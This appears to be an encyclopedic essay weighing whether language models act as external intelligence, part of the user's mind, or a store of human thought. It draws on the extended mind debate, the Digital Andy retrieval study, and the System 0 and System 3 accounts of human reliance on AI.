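# Language models as external intelligence for their users: the case for and against

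## What it means to call a language model external intelligence

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to answer requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. According to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), that company's models alone reach more than one billion active users. External intelligence is a capacity outside the user, available on request, to solve problems, including new ones. Some philosophers, psychologists and technology companies think language models give users this capacity, or even enlarge users' own minds. Others think language models instead give users access to what people have already written, and that "intelligence" is the wrong word for it.

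### How a model is made and used

Developers make a model in stages, starting with pretraining. The model takes in a stretch of human-written text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Because the text shows which token came next, the developers can compute a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. The penalty is about 0.7 if the probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to reduce the average penalty. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the result as an approximation to how language continues in any given context, which is different from a table of canned completions.

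A model at this stage continues text, so it may follow a question with four more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further. In instruction tuning, they show it requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people who say which of two answers they prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Lin stresses that all this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the assistant is not a separate layer on top of them.

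When someone types a prompt, the product around the model adds its own instructions, the conversation so far and perhaps some documents. The model returns probabilities for the next token, the product picks one, often partly at random, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The weights stay fixed during the conversation, although a company may keep the text and train a later model on it. What looks like memory in a chatbot may therefore come from the weights, the current conversation, or files that the company stores elsewhere and adds to the prompt.

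The product can also treat some of the model's output as a command, such as a search, a calculation or a database query, then carry it out and put the result back into the prompt. Lin cites GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A statement about what "the model" can do may refer to the weights alone or to the whole product, and it can easily be true of only one.

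### Three claims in one phrase

People who speak of a language model as intelligence from outside may have any of three claims in mind.

Calling a language model external intelligence can mean that it is part of the user's mind. This applies the extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. They argued that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind. Their example was Otto, a man with a failing memory who looks up in his notebook what other people would simply recall. According to *The Library Theorem* (2026), Clark has recently extended the idea to language models, as candidates for the same sort of coupling between a person and a tool. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that the model is "consulted, not extended", because Otto trusts his notebook automatically, whereas someone who uses a language model well does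 not trust it that way.

The separate-intelligence claim is that the model solves problems in its own right and the user draws on it, roughly as she would draw on an able colleague. The model does not become part of her mind. The claim does not require that the model wants or feels anything. Lin separates competence at tasks from agency, and holds that current models have a lot of competence but lack unified beliefs, intentions and consciousness.

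The stored-thought claim is that a model gives access to thinking that other people have already done and recorded. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) group models with writing, print and internet search as cultural technologies that let people use information others have gathered. They say intelligent agents act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and set themselves new goals. They think the models of early 2025 did none of this, though they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* makes the point more sharply, calling it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

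These three claims answer two different questions. The claim about the user's mind is about where her thinking stops and the world starts, while the other two are about what the model does. Nobody thinks Otto's notebook is intelligent, yet under the extended mind thesis it is part of his mind. So someone could hold both that a language model is nothing but stored human thought and that it is part of the person who uses it. But it is hard to hold both that the model solves new problems by itself and that it only passes on what people wrote.

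### From partnership to product

The hope behind external intelligence predates language models by decades. In the spring and summer of 1957, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as searching, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours putting six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed giving this preparatory work to computers, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results.

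Licklider distinguished the partnership he wanted from "mechanically extended man", a phrase he borrowed for a system in which the machine only extends the arm or the eye and there is just one organism. He wanted two dissimilar organisms, and looked forward to people thinking with a computer as they would with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own". This is an early form of the separate-intelligence claim, though the colleague he had in mind did mostly clerical work. He also thought the partnership might be temporary. He conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and guessed that people would have about 15 years to use the partnership before machines did much thinking alone, though he said the figure "may be 10 or 500".

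Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at what is now SRI International, wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect* as a research report for the US Air Force. Engelbart (1962) aimed to raise a person's ability to approach a complex situation, understand it and solve problems in it, including "problems that before seemed insoluble". He wanted to improve a whole system, made up of a trained person together with artifacts, language and methods. His example is an architect who designs a building at a screen, with a computer as "clerk". The computer draws the hillside from any angle the architect asks for, and calculates that one window will throw glare on the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart thought that people's intelligence was probably not what limited their effectiveness, and that better means of using it would help far more.

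The companies now selling language models start from nearly the opposite premise. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) describes intelligence as one of the scarcest assets in business, long limited by human time, energy and cost, and one of its headings reads "You can buy intelligence on tap". Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that "our business model should scale with the value intelligence delivers". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports that OpenAI's chief executive described intelligence as something people would buy from his company on a meter, like electricity or water.

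Language models are metered in tokens. In July 2026 OpenAI charged $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for its GPT-5.6 Luna model. Those are prices for text, but Friar grants in the same announcement that customers want the contract reviewed or the software shipped, not the tokens themselves. Statements like these show how sellers want buyers to see the product, but they are weak evidence about what it is. Not all buyers share the sellers' view. In a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, 52 per cent said they saw AI as a tool to which they give simple commands, while 46 per cent saw it as a thought partner.

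### One user, three requests

Suppose Ilse, a mathematics graduate looking for work, asks the same chatbot for three things in one evening. First, she asks it to write a job application letter. She then asks whether a medicine her doctor has just prescribed interferes with one she already takes. She has no training in pharmacology and could not tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one. Finally, she asks for help with an unsolved problem from her thesis, which is to find an arrangement of points that obeys a certain rule and has more points than any on record.

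The letter fits the stored-thought claim best. Farrell and colleagues write that someone who asks a bot for a cover letter is in "a technically mediated relationship with thousands of earlier job applicants", as well as with the workers who rated the model's outputs during training. The letter's conventions come from those people, and Ilse typed in the facts about herself. Still, no earlier applicant with her history was answering this advertisement, so the model has to fit the conventions to her facts, which a defender of the separate-intelligence claim could call a small piece of problem-solving. It matters little who is right, because Ilse can read the letter and judge its quality.

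Ilse doesn't have that safeguard with the medicines. If the answer is right, pharmacologists established it, so the stored-thought claim explains fairly well where a right answer comes from. It explains the answer on her screen less well, because the model generated that answer token by token, and unless the product ran a search, there is no source document she could open. The model also doesn't seem much like part of her mind here, since she never knew the answer, whereas Otto had once learned what he wrote in his notebook. A magazine article in Communications of the ACM makes a related point about pocket calculators. People trust them partly because they know they could do the sum themselves, and when they couldn't, they have to rely on the machine. Ilse is in the position of someone consulting an expert without yet knowing whether that expert deserves her trust.

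The model cannot be passing on an existing answer to the thesis problem, because nobody has written one down, although the definitions, the known methods and the previous record all come from human mathematicians. Systems built on language models do get new results like this. Lin describes AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to propose candidate solutions and keeps improving the ones that score best. On 67 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in most cases and beat it in several. Lin credits the new results to the search and the scoring together, not to the model alone, so if anything here counts as a separate intelligence, it may be the whole system. Ilse can confirm that the answer is right by running a short program to count the points and check the rule, even if she can't say how anyone would have thought of it.

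### Four tests of a useful description

Two people can agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. It is more productive to ask what someone gets right and wrong by thinking of the model in a particular way. Four tests for this seem fair to all sides.

A useful description should be accurate about where an answer comes from. In Ilse's letter, some of the material came from the model's weights and some from her prompt. If she had asked about the medicines with search switched on, some would have come from a page the search had just found. Material from these three sources looks alike on the screen but needs different kinds of checking.

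It should also let her predict how the model will perform on new problems. The rival claims lead to different predictions here. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or entirely novel ones. Anyone who sees a separate intelligence will expect its skill to carry over better to unfamiliar situations. Whoever makes the prediction must specify the surrounding software as well as the model, because both affect performance. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, and that the same model scored 38.3 per cent after engineers changed how the surrounding software kept its earlier reasoning and managed its context.

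The third test is whether the description leads to calibrated reliance, which means accepting a model's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. People can rely on a model too little or too much, and a description that reduces one error by increasing the other fails the test. Lin cites a 2024 randomised trial in which physicians gained little from a model that did better on its own. Those with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those with conventional resources, a difference that could be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional-resources group. Relying too much is the more familiar error. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that people working with an AI system often keep its suggestion even when it is wrong.

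Last, a description should show who controls the output and who answers for it. Unlike a notebook, which has one owner, ChatGPT has a company behind it. Friar lists a free version supported by advertising and commerce among the company's sources of income, with the condition that anything shown to people close to a decision be clearly labelled and useful. If Ilse thinks of the chatbot as part of her own mind, it is hard to see how she would account for the advertiser's influence. The separate-intelligence claim can also obscure who is responsible. When a chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a customer named Moffatt, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected that and held the airline liable. Someone can think that a model solves problems in its own right and still agree with the tribunal, because being good at a task does not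 make a model responsible for the results.

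## When a tool counts as part of its user's mind

More than twenty years before ChatGPT, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that a tool can count as part of its user's mind. They start from the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. She can rotate a shape in her head or press a button to rotate it on the screen. According to measurements the paper cites, a 90-degree rotation takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. Players often press it to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it is a way of thinking about the problem as well as moving the piece.

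If the player had a brain implant that turned shapes as fast as the computer does, most people would call the implant part of how she thinks. The button does the same job, and the obvious difference is that it sits outside her skull. Ruling it out for that reason alone would assume the point in dispute. Clark and Chalmers turn this into a general rule, which philosophers call the parity principle. Under this rule, if some part of the world does a job that we would readily call thinking inside the head, it is part of the thinking.

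### Otto and Inga

A sceptic could accept this about processing and still hold that beliefs are in the brain. Clark and Chalmers respond with a thought experiment about two people, Inga and Otto. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed it was there even before she recalled the address. Otto, whose memory is failing because of Alzheimer's disease, hears about the exhibition too, finds the address in the notebook he carries everywhere, and goes. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked.

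Clark and Chalmers say Otto believes the address written in his notebook because this belief explains what he does in the same way as Inga's belief explains what she does. If we said Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, we would have to mention the notebook to explain nearly everything he does, which they call "one step too many". It would be like explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. The two men believe different things, although they differ only in what their notebooks say.

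Clark and Chalmers consider the apparent differences between the two cases and find them all shallow. Someone could steal the notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto has to read his memories off a page, but the robot in the film *The Terminator* sees its memories displayed in front of it, and they are still memories. According to a footnote, Clark and Chalmers listed their names in order of how strongly they believed the thesis.

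### A chatbot and the four conditions

Clark and Chalmers think Otto's notebook clearly holds some of his beliefs because it has four features. It is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant. He can easily get at the information in it. He automatically endorses what he finds. The information is there because he consciously endorsed it earlier. They are unsure whether belief requires this last feature, since a person might pick up ordinary beliefs through subliminal perception. The fewer of these features a tool has, the less clearly it holds its user's beliefs. They thought the internet of 1998 would probably fail on several counts, unless the user relied on computers, trusted them and was good with them to a degree that was unusual then but no longer is.

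A chatbot on a phone is available about as often as Otto's notebook, and an occasional outage does not matter, because Otto is also without his notebook in the shower. But how constantly a tool is used depends mostly on the user. Ilse, the mathematics graduate, asked a chatbot about her medicines only once. Clark and Chalmers say they would be much less likely to credit Otto with a belief if he had consulted a guidebook only once. A programmer who has consulted the same model on every design decision for a year comes much closer to using it as Otto uses his notebook, at least for programming.

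Typing a question into a language model is easy, but the same question can get different answers on different days. Otto's notebook, in "The Extended Mind", gives the museum's address as 53rd Street every time he checks it. Saved memory makes a model's answers more consistent for facts about the user.

Saved memory also helps meet the condition that the user endorsed the information earlier. If Ilse tells the chatbot in March which medicine she takes, the product stores the name, and she asks for it again in June, her case is close to Otto's. It is less close if the product stored its own inference from a passing remark, because she may never have seen the entry, let alone endorsed it. Saved memory does not help meet the condition when she asks whether her two medicines interfere with each other, because she cannot have endorsed an answer she never knew.

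A defender might therefore want to drop this condition, which Clark and Chalmers were themselves unsure about. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, the philosopher Robert Rupert (2004) imagines that Otto has a telephone and a directory service. The operator is always available and easy to reach, and Otto accepts any number she reads out. If the other three conditions are enough, Otto already has a true belief about the phone number of everyone in the directory, which Rupert finds absurd. The problem is worse for a chatbot, because a user who trusts it would already believe much of pharmacology before asking about it.

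Keeping the condition removes the absurdity, but it also makes the boundary of skull and skin matter, because conscious endorsement happens inside the head. If nothing outside counts as a belief until the inner mind has approved it, it seems more natural to say that the inner mind is using the notebook. Rupert also considers softer conditions, such as requiring that the tool be tailored to its user or that the user caused the marks in it. But a king could order his subjects to compile a telephone directory just for him, and anyone can create an enormous database with one keystroke without knowing or believing what is in it. A chatbot's answers are both tailored to the user and caused by her prompt, so these softer conditions would let in the cases that need to be excluded.

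The defender can make a better argument from the Tetris example. The four conditions apply to stored beliefs, but the argument about the button concerned a process, and nobody has to endorse a rotated shape in advance. When Ilse works on her thesis problem with a chatbot, trying an idea, reading the reply and changing the idea, the model resembles the button more than the notebook. It can be part of her reasoning even if she didn't believe any of its replies beforehand. The claim that a model is part of its user's mind is therefore more promising for extended work on a problem than for looking up facts.

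When a company replaces one language model with another, it changes the source of every answer at once, and the user may not notice. Otto never faced such updates, though Clark and Chalmers ask whether he would believe newly added information if someone had tampered with his notebook, and they leave the question open. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes a further condition for such cases. A tool that qualifies at first may later stop qualifying, so the user must be able to keep assessing it and to decide whether to stay coupled to it. This is a stricter standard than we apply to a brain, since Inga cannot audit her own memory either. But no company has access to Inga's memory, and Oliveira is mainly worried about control.

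### Trust without checking

Automatic endorsement, which requires the user to accept what the tool provides without checking it, is the hardest condition for a chatbot to meet. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* objects that a sensible user does not trust a model the way Otto trusts his notebook. A user who never checks meets the condition, but she accepts the model's errors along with its right answers. The same paper calls automatic endorsement the dominant way human-AI teams fail. The thesis therefore seems to imply that a model counts as part of a careless user's mind but not a careful user's.

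This is awkward but consistent. Twin Otto wrote down the wrong street, and on the extended view the false address in his notebook is one of his beliefs. Someone who adopts a chatbot's wrong answer and keeps relying on it would also have a false belief. A tool can be part of a mind and still be wrong, so a company could not use the thesis to show that its product deserves trust.

The condition also allows for some checking. In a later version, which Adams and Aizawa set out and attack in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Clark asks only that the person endorse the information "more or less automatically". She should not usually scrutinise it, and should trust it about as much as something she clearly remembers. People sometimes check even clear memories, as when someone who is sure she locked the front door goes back to try the handle before a long holiday. A user who accepts most of a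 model's answers, and checks the few on which a lot depends, might therefore also meet the condition. But Clark contrasts this trust with our attitude to other people's opinions, which we do scrutinise, and a chatbot's view on two medicines looks a lot like someone else's opinion.

Whether a tool counts as part of its user's mind may also depend on the topic. Clark and Chalmers suggest that the waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals, though presumably no other beliefs. Similarly, Ilse might let the chatbot correct her spelling without checking it, but check everything it tells her about drugs. The model could then be part of her mind for spelling and an outside adviser on pharmacology. The 1998 conditions probably can't support a stronger claim than this for a chatbot, and people usually mean much more when they say that AI extends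 the mind.

Some philosophers would rather not require endorsement. In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) call something a cognitive extender if it is outside the person and coupled to her so as to enable or improve her thinking, and if she loses at least the whole benefit when it is gone. She may lose more than that if her own skill has declined while she used it. They don't argue against requiring endorsement, but their main example shows why they can do without it. Someone who knows a little of two languages works with a translation program every day. She learns where it fails, corrects sentences that make no sense, and changes how she divides the work. Together they translate much better than either could alone. She scrutinises the program constantly, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold consider that part of what makes it an extension of her.

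They count sending off a whole novel and getting it back in another language as outsourcing, not extension. They also say the tool's lack of autonomy is crucial, because working with an autonomous system is collaboration. By this standard, a chatbot that Ilse questions line by line may extend her mind, but an agent she sets to work overnight on her thesis problem does not, even if both run on the same model.

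This account includes the careful user again, but it makes the boundary harder to draw. A reading lamp also helps someone think, and she loses the whole benefit when it goes out. If the lamp isn't part of her mind, that must be because it isn't "coupled" to her in the right way, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold concede that the lines are sometimes blurry. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adopts their account but sets aside the question of classification, and instead examines what the person and tool can achieve together and what happens to the person without the tool. That seems sensible, because the idea of an extender identifies a style of working with a model that is worth studying whether or not the model is part of anyone's mind.

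Writing with a model may need its own category. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for a hybrid process between creation directed from within and creation extended into a tool. Ilse's application letter is a plausible example. She wanted a letter, but she had not intended its third sentence until the model produced it and she decided to keep it.

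### Digital Andy

Clark has also considered, with Smart and Clowes, whether a language model could have an extended mind of its own. Their paper *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. The researchers collected 58 of his publications, totalling 979,769 words without the notes, figures and reference lists. They split the text in two ways, into 7,931 paragraphs and into 1,086 longer sections. A separate model turned each piece into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings have similar lists.

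When someone types a question, an app turns it into numbers in the same way and searches the store for the closest pieces. It then pastes 20 paragraphs or five sections into the prompt, with an instruction to use them, and a language model, GPT-3.5, writes the answer. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model relies on the store roughly as Otto relies on his notebook.

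In December 2023 the researchers asked the model 20 questions, with and without the store. Without the store, and with the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant, the model did not recognize Clark's term "wideware", and when asked who Otto was, it commented on the Germanic origins of the name. It got both right with the store, but it also got both right without the store when the researchers told it to impersonate Andy Clark, so his work was evidently in its training data. The researchers took only one answer to each question and judged the quality informally, so the test was more a demonstration than a measurement.

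Much of Clark's philosophy was already in the model, which raises what Smart and colleagues call the redundancy problem. Otto, by contrast, needs his notebook because the address is not in his head. They reply with a new version of Inga, who remembers the address but looks it up in a notebook anyway. If what she reads guides her, the copy in her head does not seem to matter. Similarly, many people can multiply 777 by 999 in their heads but still use pen and paper. The copy in her head would matter if Inga read the entry and then ignored it, but Digital Andy does not seem to ignore what it retrieves. It sometimes mentioned the retrieved information against its instructions, and with the store it gave a better account of the Dark Room Problem, a puzzle from Clark's work.

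The agency problem proved harder. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to see an exhibition, but Digital Andy, meaning the model together with whatever passages it receives, does not start the search. The app takes the question, searches the store, hands the passages to the model and collects the answer, so one could just as well say that the model is part of the app's extended system. The paper therefore tentatively concludes that Digital Andy does not qualify as an extended system. According to a footnote, the authors disagree about how much the agency problem matters, and the view in the text is the lead author's. Smart and colleagues think the problem does not arise in some newer systems, in which the model itself starts a search when the probabilities of its own words suggest that its answer will be poor.

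None of this shows that a model cannot be part of its user's mind. Unlike Digital Andy, Ilse wants to know something, opens the chatbot and acts on what she reads. In this respect she is like Otto. The agency problem would apply to her only where the product acts unasked, for instance by finishing her sentence before she has thought of an ending, or by choosing which of her saved facts to put into the prompt. The reply to the redundancy problem applies fully to her case. A chatbot can be part of her thinking about things she could have worked out alone, provided its answer affects what she does.

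A small result from Digital Andy also bears on saved memory. The researchers asked it about Clark's cat, Lolo. When the app searched by paragraph, it found the passage that mentions her. When it searched by section, it missed the passage, although the words were still in the store, and the model's reply gave no indication that Clark had a cat. A fact that Ilse has saved could likewise be in the company's files and still not turn up when she needs it.

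### Causing a thought and being part of one

All four conditions describe how closely a person is connected to a tool. Adams and Aizawa think this is the wrong test. They say it relies on the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that something is part of a thinking process because it is closely connected to one. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Nerve cells that lead to a muscle make it contract, but nobody supposes that they are part of the muscle. If Adams and Aizawa are right, a chatbot could meet all four conditions and still only cause Ilse's thoughts.

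Adams and Aizawa say that whether something is part of a thinking process depends on what kind of process it is. They propose that thinking must involve states whose meaning does not come from social convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it should, but nobody had to agree on what a thought about a tree is about. The words in Otto's notebook and on Ilse's screen fail this test. Whether anything inside a language model passes it is a separate dispute.

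They also argue that brains process information by distinctive principles, which is why brains can handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while DVD players and digital cameras cannot. Machines now do all three, so this evidence is weaker than when they wrote, though they could still reply that machines do them differently. They also admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so it is easier for them to argue that close connection is not enough than to say what would be.

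Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that Adams and Aizawa's criticisms do not undermine the extended mind thesis, and that their own theory casts doubt on it only if they add some implausible further claims. Part of the disagreement is about diagrams. Clark says that someone who pictures overlapping circles to solve a logic problem is surely thinking, even though the meaning of the overlap is a convention. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention gives circles on paper their meaning, and that Clark has not shown that the mental picture gets its meaning in the same way.

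A simpler defence is that Clark and Chalmers counted the notebook as part of Otto's mind because it does the job that memory does for Inga, not merely because he is closely connected to it. The examples of the nerve and the pencil miss this argument, since a nerve does not do the job of a muscle and a pencil does not do the job of a mathematician. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) takes the same approach to AI. Its criteria are that the system and its user adapt to each other, that the system does something equivalent to what the user's own mind does, and that the two are causally coupled. Anyone who denies that a system meeting all three is part of the user's mind must either reject functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays, or name something specific and testable that the system lacks. One candidate is meaning that does not depend on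 convention, though it would be hard to test for.

Another objection to the argument from sameness of job is that the jobs are not very alike. Rupert points out that people in conversation keep track in their heads of who has said what. Trying to do this by writing in a notebook and flipping back through its pages would ruin the conversation. He thinks internal memory and written records behave so differently that a single category covering both would explain very little.

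Rupert prefers what he calls the hypothesis of embedded cognition, or the embedded view, which holds that the mind depends heavily, and in unexpected ways, on outside things without containing them. Suppose a man wants to speak to his best friend, and she is the only other living thing in the room. He can find her by looking for something that moves, without comparing every object with a detailed mental picture of her. The near-empty room saves him a lot of mental work, but it isn't part of his mind. Likewise, a historian cannot fully understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, yet that economy was not part of the invasion. Rupert says that if the embedded view explains everything the extended view does, we should keep the embedded view because it is less radical.

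A later group of extended-mind theorists dropped the requirement that tools resemble the brain. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes their view that a tool can extend thinking by complementing it, adding something the brain does badly or not at all. In one of its examples, actors who had to switch between a huge number of roles used props, plot diagrams and the positions of their bodies to remember them. Clark and Chalmers had already described language as a complement to our inner states. The case for counting language models as part of a user's mind needs this version of the thesis because, as Hernández-Orallo and Vold note, the parity argument fails when a tool does something no brain could do.

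Under complementarity, a tool no longer has to behave like memory, which weakens the objection based on the notebook in the conversation. Complementarity is less effective against Adams and Aizawa's objection. A defender who no longer claims that the tool does the same job as a part of the brain needs another reason to call it part of the process and not just one of its causes. The reason given in *Hallucinating with AI* is that the process arises from the interaction and would be different without the tool. But a muscle's contraction would also be different without the nerve, which causes the contraction but isn't part of it. For most of what people do with chatbots, then, the embedded view seems to explain as much as the extended view while assuming less. The extended view is strongest where someone has worked with one model on one kind of problem for so long that neither her skill nor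 her results make sense without it.

### What depends on who is right

Clark (2025) argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* that it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources, and that recognizing this should change how we think about the threats and promises of AI. A defender of the embedded view could accept nearly all of this and object only to the word "incorporate", which raises the question of what difference the word makes.

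Whether a tool counts as part of its user's mind may matter a good deal morally. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes matter as much as interfering with the person. Hernández-Orallo and Vold argue that if an AI tool extends a person's mind, nobody should tamper with it without her permission or take it away because she can no longer pay. They also argue that her right to privacy should cover the tool and that she alone should own what she makes with it. They wonder whether an examiner may take it away from a candidate. If the tool is part of her, an exam without it tests only part of her, though that may be the part the examiner wants to assess.

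But much of the protection does not depend on whether the tool is part of the user's mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that anyone who systematically disrupts a setting in which a person is actively reasoning owes her a justification in proportion to what they cut off, even if the AI system only supported her thinking. A company that withdraws a model could therefore owe its users an explanation either way. The paper adds that it takes evidence to tell whether a model extends someone's mind, usefully supports it or makes them harmfully dependent, and that the user is often better placed to supply this evidence than the institution making the decision.

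The choice between the views makes a clearer difference to blame. If a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis with a diagnostic system that counts as part of her mind, the mistake looks like her own. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that developers may come to carry less of the responsibility as a result, and that companies may put "extended" people into jobs where the rules forbid a machine to act alone. On the embedded view, the doctor has used a product that someone else built, and it remains natural to ask whether they built it well. A company that sells a chatbot may therefore benefit when users think of the chatbot as part of themselves.

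## Theories that treat the model as a separate system in human reasoning

Psychologists have mostly left the boundary of the mind to philosophers, but several have asked at what point in a judgment a language model contributes. Their answers start from dual-process theory, which holds that people think in two ways. System 1 is fast and intuitive, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made these labels famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought, which comes from System 1, is that the ball costs 10 cents. Anyone who uses System 2 to check finds that the total would then be $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. In many versions of the theory, System 2 starts only when something about the first answer seems wrong or uncertain.

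Both systems are inside the head. Two groups of researchers now propose adding the language model as another system outside it. In one group's theory, the model comes in before the user starts to think. In the other's, it replaces thinking she would otherwise have to do.

### System 0

Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of the Sacred Heart in Milan, told Communications of the ACM how he came to the idea. He and a colleague both opened Google Maps to find somewhere to have dinner in Los Angeles. The app showed them very different restaurants because it had adapted each map to the user's past behaviour. Each could still choose by gut feeling or careful comparison, but only among the restaurants on his own screen.

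Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024), in *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, call this layer System 0. They chose the zero because AI prepares the information that the other two systems use. Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, explain that a person's System 0 is spread across all the AI systems she deals with, rather than located in one device or program, and includes only the information she has the skills and time to access. They also treat System 0 as a matter of degree. A product fits the concept better the more it learns from her behaviour, the less she notices it, and the more it selects what deserves her attention before she asks anything.

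Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues defend a version of the extended mind thesis in *System 0* (2025). They argue that AI systems already meet key conditions for being part of someone's thinking, such as reliability, trust and adaptation to the individual. The 2024 proposal called AI System 0, rather than ranking it with Systems 1 and 2, on the view that AI can extend a mind without itself understanding anything.

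Suppose Ilse asks a search engine her question about the two medicines. After she types the first name, the search box suggests "and alcohol", but she ignores this and types the second name. A language model's summary above the results mentions drowsiness in its first line and leaves out a rarer effect on the heart. Her System 1 response is relief, because drowsiness sounds harmless. If she uses System 2 at all, it is to consider whether she has to drive in the mornings. She concludes that she can take both. Her reasoning about drowsiness may have been good, but she had no reason to consider an effect on her heart.

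The theory therefore predicts that careful thinking will protect her less than she expects. It also predicts that a system can affect people who haven't consulted it. Ganapini and colleagues describe drivers who see the route on the screen as the way there rather than as advice. They also give an admittedly speculative example of a watch that notifies its wearer that she is tired before she has wondered about it.

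### System 3

Shaw and Nave (2026), both at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, present a theory in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that starts when someone asks a model a question. They add a System 3, or artificial cognition, with four properties. It is external, because it runs outside the nervous system. It is automated and data-driven, so its answers are only as good as the data behind them. It is also dynamic, meaning it responds to the user as she goes along. They say it is "not a metaphorical system, but a functional cognitive agent", and that it can either supplement a person's own thinking or replace it.

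Suppose Ilse asks a chatbot about her two medicines, and it tells her they are safe together. She may already have noticed that both make her sleepy, ask about that, compare the reply with the leaflet in the box, and then decide. This is cognitive offloading, since she has handed over part of the task while System 2 stays in charge. Or she may have only a faint intuition, read a confident answer and adopt it as her own judgment, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. She can end up with the same belief either way, but only offloading gives her much chance of catching a mistake.

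Some routes are mixed. For example, an answer that contradicts what Ilse expected could make her think harder than she would have alone. Shaw and Nave also describe an "autopilot" route, in which the question goes to System 3 and the answer comes back without any human thought. Ilse seems unable to take this route, because she at least has to read the reply. The route fits an AI agent that answers her email unasked, but then it seems odd to call the result her judgment.

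The theory predicts that a user who surrenders to the model will be right when the model is right and wrong when it is wrong, and that she will feel more confident in both cases. Shaw and Nave report this pattern from experiments in which they secretly varied whether a chatbot's answers were correct. The theory also predicts that anything that gets her to check, such as a reward for accuracy, will reduce the damage. The two theories therefore imply different remedies for Ilse's error. She should scrutinise the answer if her error is surrender. If the error comes from System 0, she won't learn about her heart by scrutinising the summary, and someone has to change what reaches her.

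Ganapini and colleagues think System 3 is a new name for deference, such as when a patient accepts a doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning. They expect that Shaw and Nave's results would hold if a confident human adviser gave the same answers. This is a fair challenge, and an experiment could test it. But they also cite, as evidence for System 0, Glickman and Sharot's finding that people's biases grew more after they interacted with AI than after they interacted with other people. If AI does have a larger effect than other people, Shaw and Nave can also use this finding to answer the charge that surrender is ordinary deference.

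Ganapini and colleagues also object that nobody surrenders to themselves, so a system that users surrender to cannot be part of their minds. Shaw and Nave could accept most of this, since they say that System 3 stays outside the person and only its consequences become internal. But they invite the objection when Shaw says, in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that System 3 "brings AI into the human cognitive architecture".

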